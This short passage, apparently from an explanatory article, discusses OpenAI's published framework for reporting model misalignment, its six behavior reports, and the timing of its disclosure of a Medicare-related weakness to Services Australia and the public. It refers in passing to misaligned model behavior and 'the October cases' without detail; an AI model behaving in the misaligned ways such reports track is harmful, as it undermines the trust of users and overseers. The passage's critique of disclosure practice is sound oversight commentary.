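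On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on its models' behavior over the previous six months. A voluntary system like this can cover events that no law reaches, including the October cases, but the company decides what to publish and when. OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least a month by then, and the public learned of it only the following week. OpenAI had a good reason not to tell the public on September 16, because Services Australia had confirmed the weakness only the day before, but it had much less reason to wait until September 10 to tell the agency.
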